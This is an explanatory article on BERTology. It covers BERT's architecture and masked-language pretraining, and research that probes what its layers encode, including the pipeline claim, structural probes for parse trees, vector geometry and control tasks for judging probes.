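# BERTology: the research field that grew up around what BERT encodes

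## BERT, and why so many researchers began to study it

BERTology is the study of what BERT and closely related language models represent and how they work. BERT, short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, is a neural network that turns text into a list of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. Jacob Devlin, Ming-Wei Chang, Kenton Lee and Kristina Toutanova of Google described it in a paper of 11 October 2018, and Google put the code and trained weights online on 31 October. The model beat the best earlier systems on eleven language tasks, and anyone with a single graphics processor could adapt it to their own task. Its designers could explain exactly how they had built and trained it, but not exactly what it had learned, because nobody had programmed that in. Training had stored it in 110 million or more numerical parameters.

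### One sentence through the network

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses the sentence "penguins are flightless birds", with some words hidden, as a training example. BERT's vocabulary holds only 30,000 entries, so the software first cuts rarer words into word pieces. "Flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", and "penguins" becomes "penguin" and "##s", with the hash marks showing that a piece continues a word. The software then adds a classification token, CLS, at the front and a separator, SEP, at the end, which turns the original four words into eight tokens.

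Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the word piece, one for its position, and one for its segment (BERT can take two texts at once, with a SEP after each). In the smaller of the two published models, this vector has 768 numbers. So far the vector for "birds" contains nothing about penguins or flight, and it would be the same in any text with "birds" in seventh place.

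The layers change that. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, the survey that gave the field its standard map, describe BERT as a stack of Transformer encoder layers, each with several attention heads. A head computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update "are", the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each of the eight tokens, and converts the eight results into positive weights that add up to one. For tokens *i* and *j*, with queries and keys of length *d* (64 in BERT), the weight is

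weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

and the head's output for token *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A head that put most of its weight on "##s" when updating "are" would be carrying the plural ending of the subject over to the verb. The layer combines the outputs of its heads, runs the result through a small fully connected network, and at both steps adds the incoming vector back in, so that information from below can pass upward unchanged.

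After the last layer there are still eight vectors, but each now depends on the whole sentence. These vectors and those from every lower layer are BERT's representations. An analyst can save all of them, along with the attention weights of every head, and most of BERTology is the study of this material.

| | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 16 |
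| Attention heads in all | 144 | 384 |
| Numbers in each token's vector | 768 | 1,024 |
| Parameters | 110 million | 340 million |
| Chips used for four days of pretraining | 16 | 64 |

### Pretraining on hidden words

Most language models of the time learned by predicting the next word from the words to its left. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018), a blog post for the release, illustrates the drawback with the sentence "I accessed the bank account", where a left-to-right model must represent "bank" from "I accessed the" alone, without "account", which shows what kind of bank is meant. Letting the model look both ways does not work because, in a network of several layers, information about the word to be predicted would reach its own position through the neighbouring words and make the prediction trivial.

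BERT's designers got around this by hiding words, a procedure they call masked language modelling. They pick 15% of the tokens at random and train the network to recover the originals from the context on both sides. A special mask token replaces the chosen token 80% of the time, a random token replaces it 10% of the time, and the chosen token stays unchanged the remaining 10%. They mix the replacements because the mask token never occurs in ordinary use, and a network that only made predictions at mask tokens might form poor vectors for real words. With the mixture, any token might be wrong, so the network needs a usable representation of every position. The mixture mattered mainly for people who read the vectors directly. When Devlin and colleagues used the mask token every time, accuracy after further training hardly changed, but the F1 score (a 0-to-100 measure that combines precision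 and recall) of a system that recognised names from BERT's frozen vectors fell from 94.9 to 94.0.

The second pretraining task was next-sentence prediction. The network received two passages and used the CLS token's vector to predict whether the second had followed the first in the corpus or came from elsewhere. Half the pairs were consecutive passages. The final model was right for 97 to 98% of pairs. Both tasks used text from English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words), and training passed over this corpus about forty times.

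### Fine-tuning, and the results that drew attention

A pretrained BERT can do little besides fill in blanks. To adapt it to a task, a user fine-tunes it by adding one output layer and continuing training on labelled examples, which adjusts all the parameters slightly. For a task with three possible answers, such as whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, the new layer in BERT-base needs a 3-by-768 weight matrix, which adds 2,304 parameters to the existing 110 million. Fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights took at most an hour for each result in the paper on one of Google's cloud processors, or a few hours on a graphics card.

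On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks with a public leaderboard, BERT-large scored 80.5, against 72.8 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT. The most informative comparison is between GPT and the smaller BERT-base, which was deliberately made the same size and had nearly the same architecture, except that GPT could use only the context to the left of each word. BERT-base averaged 79.6 on the GLUE tasks compared, against GPT's 75.1, though BERT had also seen about four times as much text. On SQuAD 1.1, where a system must mark the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, BERT reached an F1 of 93.2, above the human score of 91.2. That result came from combining seven fine-tuned models with extra training data; the best single model reached 91.8. On the harder SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the passage, BERT scored five points above earlier systems but six below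 humans.

In hindsight, one minor experiment in the same paper looks like a first piece of BERTology. Devlin and colleagues froze BERT-base and trained a separate network to find names using only its vectors. This network reached an F1 of 91.0 with the starting vectors, 94.9 with the last layer, 95.6 with the second-to-last layer, and 96.1 with the last four layers joined together. Full fine-tuning reached 96.4. So BERT's vectors already contained nearly everything the task required before fine-tuning, and the second-to-last layer was more useful than the last.

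### What researchers were already studying

Researchers were examining language networks in this way before BERT. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the interpretability communities, traces focused work on linguistic structure in neural models back to 2016. Most of that work was on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and keep a running summary in a vector.

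Tal Linzen and colleagues asked in 2016 whether such a network could keep a verb in agreement with its subject when other nouns came between them. This is a good test of grammar because the noun nearest the verb often differs in number from the subject, as "fence" does from "dogs" in "the dogs near the fence bark". In 2016 and 2017, Allyson Ettinger, Yossi Adi, Yonatan Belinkov and their respective colleagues instead trained small classifiers to predict linguistic properties from a network's internal vectors, reasoning that a classifier could succeed only if the vectors carried some information about the property. Researchers came to call such classifiers probes. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many early probing papers found that lower layers encode local features of the text, which matched earlier findings in computer vision.

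In early 2018, Matthew Peters and colleagues released ELMo, BERT's closest forerunner. Older methods gave each word one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank". ELMo computed a new vector for each occurrence of a word. It ran two recurrent language models over the sentence, one from left to right and the other from right to left, and joined their vectors. The two models were trained separately, so neither could use the other's half of the context when computing its own vectors. Users fed the joined vectors as extra features into a network designed for their task. Later that year, Peters and colleagues published *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, a study of what such models represent.

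By the time BERT appeared, analysts had methods, some favourite phenomena to study and, from 2018, their own workshop, BlackboxNLP. GLUE, the benchmark that made BERT famous, was first presented there. BERT gave analysts a far more interesting model to study and drew in many others who had not done such work before.

### Why BERT in particular

Analysts most often said they studied BERT because it worked and nobody knew why. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), an early study of its attention heads, opens by noting that the mechanisms behind its performance "still remain unclear". Rogers and colleagues add that Transformers, unlike some earlier architectures, have little cognitive motivation. Their design did not come from a theory of how people process language, so no such theory was available to explain their success.

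BERT's designers attributed its performance to its use of context from both sides and to its two pretraining tasks, and they tested this by training variants on the same data. Removing next-sentence prediction lowered accuracy on one question-answering task from 88.4 to 84.9. Restricting this variant to leftward context lowered its SQuAD score from 87.9 to 77.8. The second result has held up better than the first. Several later studies that Rogers and colleagues review found that dropping next-sentence prediction did no harm, or even helped slightly. Even a clean experiment of this type shows only which training method produces the better model, not what that model computes or whether its high scores come from anything a linguist would recognise as grammar or meaning.

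Researchers also studied BERT because they were curious about language. In an early review of the field, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out that BERT learned from text alone, which makes it a test of how much anyone could learn from text without a body or a social life. He also gives a practical reason to study it, because a model that relies on accidental patterns in its training data may fail or discriminate when people use it.

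Researchers would not have written so many papers about BERT if it had been hard to obtain. Google released both sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits nearly any use. On 5 November 2018, within a week of the release, Google announced that the company Hugging Face had made a version for PyTorch, a rival to Google's own programming framework, that could load the same weights. Hugging Face later added functions to its library to help researchers access the model's internal representations. A university group could also run the smaller model, with 110 million parameters, on hardware it already owned, whereas GPT-3, less than two years later, had 175 billion, roughly 1,600 times as many.

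Running BERT took much less computation than pretraining a new model. Devlin and Chang expected that most researchers who used BERT would never pretrain a model of their own, and Rogers and colleagues note that the size of these models limited experiments with pretraining. Analysts therefore worked mostly on the pretrained models that Google had published. This made their results easy to compare, but it also meant that a large literature was based on only a few training runs.

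### The word "BERTology" and the questions behind it

It is not clear who coined the name. One of the earliest known uses is in Hugging Face's software documentation, where the page *BERTology* describes a growing field concerned with the inner workings of "large-scale transformers like BERT (that some call 'BERTology')". The page is undated, but it cites a paper from June 2019, so the text cannot be older than that. An early copy still links to the company's library under its first name, pytorch-pretrained-BERT, which suggests that the page is not much newer than the paper. Trott's blog review *BERTology*, also undated, discusses papers from 2019 and mentions a "trending subfield sometimes called BERTology". Both sources use the word as one already in circulation. According to The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky then made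 the name semi-official with their survey, which covered about 40 papers in its first version of February 2020 and some 150 in the final one.

The scope of BERTology has always been loose. Trott uses the term for the study of BERT's own inner workings. *The curious case of developmental BERTology* (2020) includes variants such as RoBERTa, which keeps BERT's architecture but trains it longer on more text, and DistilBERT, a compressed copy. Hugging Face built its analysis tools for GPT and GPT-2 too, although those models process each word using only the text before it. The survey covers proposals for training BERT better and making it smaller, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), which counts papers under the heading "BERT-ology", includes any that adapted BERT into a new model. A definition that wide covers much of the language engineering of 2019 and 2020. The narrower sense,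 research into what BERT and its close relatives represent and how they work, describes a body of work in which researchers argue with one another.

Those studies address three questions, which the penguin example can illustrate. First, does the vector for "are" contain the information that the subject is plural? Second, if it does, in which layer does the information appear, and which heads bring it there? Third, when BERT has to fill in a hidden verb, does that information affect its choice of "are" over "is", or would it make the same choice based on word pairs common in its training text? Trott's description of the field covers the first two, what information BERT picks up and where. The third is harder and became prominent more slowly. Rogers and colleagues quote a warning by Ian Tenney and colleagues, whose own work was on the first two questions, that "the observation of a pattern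 does not tell us how it is used". Finding the plural information in a vector shows that a classifier can use it. To find out whether BERT uses it, an analyst has to remove or alter that information and see whether the predicted verb changes.

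## Probing: reading linguistic structure out of BERT's vectors

BERT's vectors are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they encode that "penguins" is plural. To find out, analysts used the probes they had already used on recurrent networks. The best-known claims about what BERT encodes and where come from four studies published in 2019. Three tested the network layer by layer on a range of tasks, and the fourth looked for whole parse trees in the geometry of the vectors.

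### Training and scoring a probe

The analyst starts with sentences that people have annotated, for example with the part of speech of every word. BERT processes these sentences with its weights frozen, and the analyst saves the vectors from one layer. The analyst then trains a small classifier on most of the sentences to predict the annotations from the saved vectors, and tests it on the rest. Repeating this for every layer shows where a property is easiest to read.

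In the simplest case the classifier is linear. Given a vector **h** of 768 numbers, it computes

scores = *W***h** + **b**

where *W* has one row of 768 weights for each possible label and **b** has one number for each label. The label with the highest score is the prediction. A probe for singular against plural has two rows, so it has 1,538 adjustable numbers, and training changes only these. For the penguin sentence the analyst would hide the verb first, because "are" gives the answer away, and train the probe on the vector at the hidden position.

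Some properties belong to pairs of words, such as whether one word depends grammatically on another. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, gave their probe both words' vectors and their element-by-element product. They matched every true pair with a false one, made by swapping the governing word for a random word from the same sentence, so that random guessing would be right half the time.

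A probe's score means little without a baseline. Many English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a classifier given only the word itself will do well. On standard newspaper text, Liu and colleagues' linear probe tagged 97.0% of words correctly from BERT-base's best layer and 90.5% from the fixed word vectors of GloVe, an older method. BERT therefore gains 6.5 points by reading the context. A BERT with random weights is another useful baseline, since even a random network passes on a good deal of information about its input. Control tasks, which use arbitrary labels to measure how much the probe can learn by itself, came slightly later.

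### The pipeline claim

Before networks like BERT, language software usually worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, a second parsed the sentence, and others found names, worked out who did what to whom, and matched expressions that referred to the same person or thing. Each program used the output of the ones before it. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) concludes that BERT's layers follow the same order.

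*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called edge probing, and found that models like BERT represent syntax well but do only slightly better than fixed word vectors on semantic tasks. Edge probing turns every task into labelling one or two stretches of text. Take the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", from a baseball report, where "smoked" means "beat" and "toronto" means the team. To classify the name, the probe receives the vector for "toronto" and must label it "organisation". To identify the semantic role, it receives the vectors for "smoked" and "toronto" and must label Toronto as the one that was smoked. The probe can't see the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses about the context must already be in those vectors.

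Tenney, Das and Pavlick applied this to eight tasks: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, names, semantic roles, coreference, relations between nouns, and "proto-roles" (finer properties of the participants in an event). They used two measures to locate each task in the network.

For the first, the probe receives a weighted mixture of all the layers and learns the weights *s* along with everything else. With **h**ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ for the vector of token *i* at layer *l*, the mixture is

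**h**ᵢ = γ Σₗ *s*ₗ **h**ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

where the weights are positive and add up to one, and γ is a learned scaling factor. The sum Σₗ *l* · *s*ₗ is the "centre of gravity", the average layer that the probe draws on.

For the second, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes. The first had only layer 0, the vectors that enter the network before any context, and each later probe had one more layer than the last. The gain from layer *l* is Δₗ, the score with layers 0 to *l* minus the score with layers 0 to *l* − 1. The "expected layer" is

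Σₗ *l* · Δₗ / Σₗ Δₗ, summed from layer 1 upwards.

Suppose a three-layer network scored 80 with layer 0 alone, then 88, 92 and 94 with layers 1, 2 and 3 added in turn. The gains are 8, 4 and 2, so the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 2) / 14, or about 1.6. This calculation leaves out the 80 points scored at layer 0 and the 6 points that no layer supplied. That matters for easy tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. In the texts where Tenney and colleagues followed individual sentences, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already right at layer 0, so the expected layer for that task describes a small and unusual minority of words.

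On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base and BERT-large showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth. The syntactic tasks tended to depend on a few layers, while the semantic tasks drew on many. For noun relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform, so these tasks are hard to assign to a stage. Names are also hard to place, because many could be classified by layer 1 and the rest only gradually over all the layers above.

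The two measures put the linguistic tasks in the same order but at different layers. In BERT-large, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that many examples can be guessed in the early layers from shallow statistics and that only the hard ones need the higher layers. They noticed that the largest weights tend to fall at or just above the last layer that improves the score. On this evidence, a statement such as "BERT does parsing in layer 5" depends heavily on the choice of measure.

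The order often differed in individual sentences. A conference poster by Tenney and colleagues gives the layers for the baseball example in BERT-base. The probes identified the semantic role of "toronto" by layer 2 or 3, but changed their label for the name from a place to an organisation only between layers 3 and 7. A fixed pipeline would have classified the name first. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is a television network, the label for "today" changed from a date to an organisation in layers 4 and 5, while its part of speech was still changing from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5. Tenney and colleagues call their study exploratory and say that the pipeline is an average over many sentences.

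### The best layer for each task

Liu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on every layer of six models, including both sizes of BERT, for each of seventeen tasks. The table gives the results for six of the tasks, with the best layer in brackets. Supertagging assigns each word a detailed grammatical category that nearly determines the parse, and chunking divides a sentence into short phrases.

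| Task | GloVe | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 90.5 | 97.0 (6) | 96.7 (13–14) |
| Chunking | 62.3 | 92.6 (7) | 93.6 (14) |
| Supertagging | 71.6 | 93.7 (8) | 94.3 (16) |
| Finding grammatical dependencies | 74.1 | 88.8 (9) | 89.6 (17) |
| Recognising names | 53.2 | 82.7 (9) | 84.4 (17) |
| Finding coreference | 73.0 | 76.9 (11) | 81.1 (21) |

Tagging and chunking, which come near the start of a classical pipeline, worked best halfway up the network, but accuracy varied little across layers. In BERT-base, tagging accuracy rose from 93.8% at layer 1 to 95.8% at layer 2, then stayed between 95.8% and 97.0%. The tags are mostly available by layer 2 and only slightly easier to read at layer 6, so the later peak is weak evidence against basic syntax belonging to the lower layers. Tenney and colleagues' expected layer is sensitive to where information first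 becomes available, whereas a best-layer comparison picks out the peak, even if accuracy there is only a fraction of a point higher.

The peaks in the table also move to higher layers in roughly the pipeline's order, from tagging to coreference, and they come at about the same relative depth in both models. The study therefore gives some support to the ordering, though it contradicts the idea that low layers are the best place to look for simple grammar. Liu and colleagues explained the ordering differently. They thought it unlikely that the upper layers exist to encode meaning, and believed that those layers contain some semantic information because it is incidentally useful for the pretraining task.

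Probes of the top layers did poorly on most tasks. Tagging accuracy fell to 92.6% at BERT-large's last layer, closer to layer 0's 89.8% than to the peak. Liu and colleagues suspected that a fixed-size vector must lose general information to make room for what the pretraining task requires. They could test this only on ELMo variants, where the layers best at predicting neighbouring words did tend to score worst on the probing tasks.

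Although simple, a linear probe on BERT outperformed the best published systems that did not use pretraining on two tasks, detecting grammatical errors and classifying the meanings of prepositions. It was much less successful at coreference, where BERT-base scored only four points above GloVe. A low score can also result from the probe's limitations. With ELMo's vectors, a linear probe scored 67.5 at naming the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree, a probe with a hidden layer scored 78.8, and one that could itself use the context scored 85.0. Claims about how much syntax a vector contains therefore need to specify the probe.

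### Surface at the bottom, meaning at the top?

*What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) proposed a simpler division, with surface features in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. It used ten tasks about whole sentences, and its probes read only BERT-base's vector for the CLS token.

| Task | Category | Best layer | Score there | Score at layer 12 |
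|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Which words occur | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the parse tree | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Top-level phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Disturbed word order | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Tense of the main verb | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
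| A randomly replaced word | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Two clauses swapped | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

Rogers and colleagues doubt the part about semantics, with good reason given Jawahar and colleagues' figures. Only one of the five semantic tasks did best at the top of the network. Subject number, another of the five, peaked at layer 6, while two syntactic tasks, parse-tree depth and disturbed word order, peaked at layers 6 and 9. The categories are also debatable, since many linguists would class singular and plural as grammar. The part about surface features is sounder, because those tasks do peak earliest.

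The study's comparison with an untrained network is more convincing. At layer 6, the probe for subject number scored 21.9 points higher with trained BERT than with the untrained network, so pretraining clearly added information the probe could use. But for sentence length, the probe at layer 12 scored 69.5 with trained BERT and 90.9 with random weights. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that BERT stores more complex information as it trains and loses some simple information, such as sentence length.

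Jawahar and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about phrases from Liu and colleagues, using the same annotated dataset. Jawahar and colleagues sorted vectors for whole phrases into ten clusters without any training labels, then measured how well the clusters matched the types of phrase, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was 0.38 at layer 1 and only 0.16 at layer 8, so they placed phrase information in the lower layers. Liu and colleagues' linear probe, which worked from single words, scored 75.6 at layer 1 and 92.6 at layer 7. Both results can be true because clustering depends on whatever makes vectors differ most, while a trained probe can pick out a faint signal. Phrase type may be among the most prominent differences at layer 1 and still be easier to extract at layer 7, even if other information is more prominent there.

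The test sentences matter as much as the method. Jawahar and colleagues also probed for subject-verb agreement with the verb hidden, and sorted the examples by how many nouns between the subject and verb differed from the subject in grammatical number.

| Layer | No such nouns | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 40.4 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 94.4 | 53.0 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 95.5 | 73.8 | 48.9 |
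| 12 | 94.1 | 62.8 | 46.4 |

An analyst could report that layer 1 handles agreement after testing easy sentences, but layer 8 or 9 after testing hard ones. Even in those later layers, the probe did worse than chance when four distracting nouns came between the subject and the verb. This suggests that the probe had learned to follow nearby nouns, which works in most sentences. Two tasks whose test sets differ in difficulty will therefore seem to occupy different layers, even if BERT handles both in the same ones.

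### The challenge to the pipeline

In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) raised early doubts about the pipeline. They probed a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT, which was trained on many languages, using Dutch tasks. They found that information was spread over different parts of the network even within part-of-speech tagging, and that the pipeline "might not be as neat as it seems". Each layer had its own specialisations, and they recommended combining layers rather than choosing the one with the best overall score. Liu and colleagues had already found that a mixture of BERT's layers beat the best single layer on most tasks.

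Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) challenged the separation into stages most directly, in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* They re-examined the experiments of both Jawahar's and Tenney's groups and concluded that the separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". They also built a probe, GridLoc, which accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers, and used it to find stronger regularities than those tied to layer depth. They concluded that BERT's structure does have a linguistic basis, but that depth may be the wrong way to explain it.

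Jawahar and colleagues read only the CLS token in each sentence, so they could not tell whether the same information was easier to find at other positions. The random seed could also matter, because the gaps between neighbouring layers are so small. In Liu and colleagues' results for tagging with BERT-base, layers 5 to 9 all lie within 0.3 points of one another, and starting the probe from different random weights might well change their order.

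The evidence supports only a weak version of the pipeline claim. Averaged over many sentences, probes for simple grammatical properties need fewer layers than probes for coreference. This is far from showing that BERT tags words in one layer and uses those tags to parse the sentence in the next.

### Parse trees as distances

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for the parse trees of whole sentences in BERT's vectors. A parse tree connects each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of connections on the path between them. Hewitt and Manning tested whether some linear transformation of BERT's vectors makes the distances between the vectors match the distances in the tree.

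The transformation is a matrix *B*, the same for every sentence. For words *i* and *j* with vectors **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ, the probe's predicted distance is

*d*_B(*i*, *j*) = ‖*B*(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)‖²

which means subtracting one vector from the other, multiplying by *B*, and adding up the squares of the resulting numbers. The probe learns *B* from sentences that people have parsed, by minimising the gap between this value and the true distance in the tree, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence.

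Take "dogs near fences bark". In the style of parse that Hewitt and Manning use, "dogs" depends on "bark", "near" on "dogs" and "fences" on "near", so the tree is a simple chain: bark – dogs – near – fences. Suppose that a very small network gave these words four-number vectors:

- bark: (0, 0, 0, 5)
- dogs: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- near: (1, 1, 0, 3)
- fences: (1, 1, 1, 4)

The fourth number stands for something unrelated to syntax. Let *B* keep the first three numbers and drop the fourth. For "dogs" and "bark", the difference between the full vectors is (1, 0, 0, −5), with a squared length of 26. After applying *B*, the difference is (1, 0, 0), with a squared length of 1.

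| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance before *B* | After *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| bark, dogs | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| dogs, near | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| near, fences | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| bark, near | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| dogs, fences | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| bark, fences | 3 | 4 | 3 |

To recover the tree, the analyst links the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and skips any link that would close a loop. Before applying *B*, this connects "bark" to "fences", its neighbour in the sentence, and leaves "dogs" until last. Applying *B* first gives the correct chain. Squared distances suit trees because, as in this example, each step can move one unit at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two words then equals the number of steps between them. Real vectors fit only approximately, and training has to find the right directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

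Distances do not show which of two connected words depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to make the squared length of each transformed vector match the word's depth in the tree. In the example, the squared lengths of the transformed vectors are 0 for "bark", 1 for "dogs", 2 for "near" and 3 for "fences", which puts "bark" at the root.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's explanation of the method, says that the quality of the trees from ELMo and BERT surprised him and Manning. The probe could not learn to parse from ELMo's starting vectors, which contain no context, so the probe's matrix *B* could not supply the trees by itself. Hewitt also tested layer 16 of BERT-large on sentences with a singular subject and more and more plural nouns before the verb. The trees had mistakes that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the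 subject and its verb stayed close together. This held even when he changed the verb to the wrong number, so the probe was probably doing more than matching singular with singular.

Jawahar and colleagues used a different method to find tree structure in BERT's vectors. They trained simple networks to reconstruct those vectors from word vectors combined with a description of each word's position, and compared several kinds of description. From layer 5 upwards, a word's position in a parse tree gave a smaller error than its position in a random tree or its position counted from either end of the sentence.

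Squared distance may not be the best way to read out the trees. Other researchers later gave an ordinary parser the same small set of parameters as the structural probe and ran both on multilingual BERT. The parser recovered more correct connections in seven of nine languages and scored 11.1 points higher in English, but the structural probe was better at predicting distances. According to Hewitt, a probe cannot show whether a model has learned syntax, only whether the model encodes syntax in a form that this probe can extract.

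### A narrow cone of vectors

Other researchers studied the geometry of the vectors without training a probe. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared vectors from BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, unrelated words would have an average similarity of about 0. Ethayarajh found that in every layer the vectors instead occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have somewhat similar vectors.

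A component common to all the vectors is enough to produce such a cone. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the parts that differ, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are at right angles. Comparing words by raw cosine similarity can therefore mislead, because a value that looks high may be ordinary for that layer. The common component is much less of a problem for probes. The structural probe subtracts one vector from another, which cancels anything they share, and a linear classifier can absorb a constant offset into **b**.

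Ethayarajh also measured how much a word's vector depends on its context. Vectors for two occurrences of the same word were more alike than vectors for two different words, but this resemblance was much weaker in the upper layers. On average, a single fixed vector for each word could account for less than 5% of the variation among its occurrences, in every layer of all three models. This is compatible with Tenney and colleagues' probe getting 89% of part-of-speech tags right from layer 0, where the vectors contain no context, because a probe can easily read a property that accounts for very little of the variation among vectors. A high probing score therefore does not show that the property is a large part of what the vector represents.

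### The same questions for newer models

By 2025 researchers usually studied models that predict the next word, with far more parameters and training text than BERT. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models in six languages for lexical identity, which "walk" and "walked" share, and inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share. They trained linear probes and small non-linear ones on every layer.

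A linear probe could recover inflection at every layer. This agrees with the flat tagging curves from BERT and does not fit easily with accounts that assign basic grammar to a particular stage. Lexical identity was prominent in the early layers and harder to recover linearly in later ones. Jawahar and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT, where the probe for which words occur in a sentence did best at layer 4. But inflection and lexical identity both belong to the bottom of the classical pipeline, so these results don't show whether semantic roles and coreference still come later.

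*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from Hewitt and Manning's proposal that large language models build a subspace in which distances follow the parse tree. It tests whether the structural probe and a newer one detect abstract syntax or rely on heuristics and statistics, using a range of linguistic conditions. Words that depend on each other are often adjacent, so a probe could recover many correct connections by favouring neighbours. A sentence like "Dogs near fences bark" can show whether a probe does this, because "fences" is next to the verb but "dogs" is its subject.

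Li and Subramani's finding about lexical identity also affects how to interpret the older layer curves, nearly all of which came from linear or very small probes. When such a curve falls in the upper layers, as it did for word content in BERT, the information may have disappeared or may have taken a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

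## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

Liu and colleagues' linear probe tagged 97% of words correctly from BERT's vectors, a result with two possible explanations. BERT might have computed each word's part of speech and stored it in a form that a simple classifier can use. Or the vectors might only identify the words, and the probe might have learned from a large tagged corpus which tag goes with which word. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers devised several ways to tell these explanations apart, and some researchers came to doubt that the distinction made sense.

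### Untrained networks that tag well

The first warning came a month before BERT, in Zhang and Bowman's (2018) *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They compared recurrent networks trained on several tasks, including translation and next-word prediction, with a network left at its random starting weights. They froze all the networks and trained probes with 1,000 hidden units to tag parts of speech, varying the amount of tagged text the probes could learn from.

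| Share of tagged text used | Untrained network, first layer | Best trained network | Each word's most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

When probes were trained on all the tagged text, the probe on the trained network was only about three points more accurate than the one on the untrained network. With 1% of the text, a few hundred sentences, the gap was twenty points, and the probe on the untrained network was less accurate than a table listing each word's most frequent tag.

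A random network can score this well because it always mixes a word with its neighbours in the same way, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. Zhang and Bowman checked this by training probes to identify a nearby word from the vector at a given position. The probes did better on the untrained network than on any of the trained ones. Since the trained networks kept less information about neighbouring words but still allowed more accurate tagging, memorised word combinations cannot account for their advantage.

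In the experiment, the benefit of training was either three points or twenty, depending on how much data analysts gave the probe. The method included no rule for choosing which figure to report.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's own contribution. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. "Penguins", for example, might always be tagged as a determiner. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags from the same vectors. No language model could have learned the random tags in pretraining, so the probe had to memorise the tag for each word. A probe that can do this will score well on the test, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences.

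They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

Their figures come from the first contextual layer of ELMo, BERT's recurrent forerunner. They did not test BERT.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
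| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

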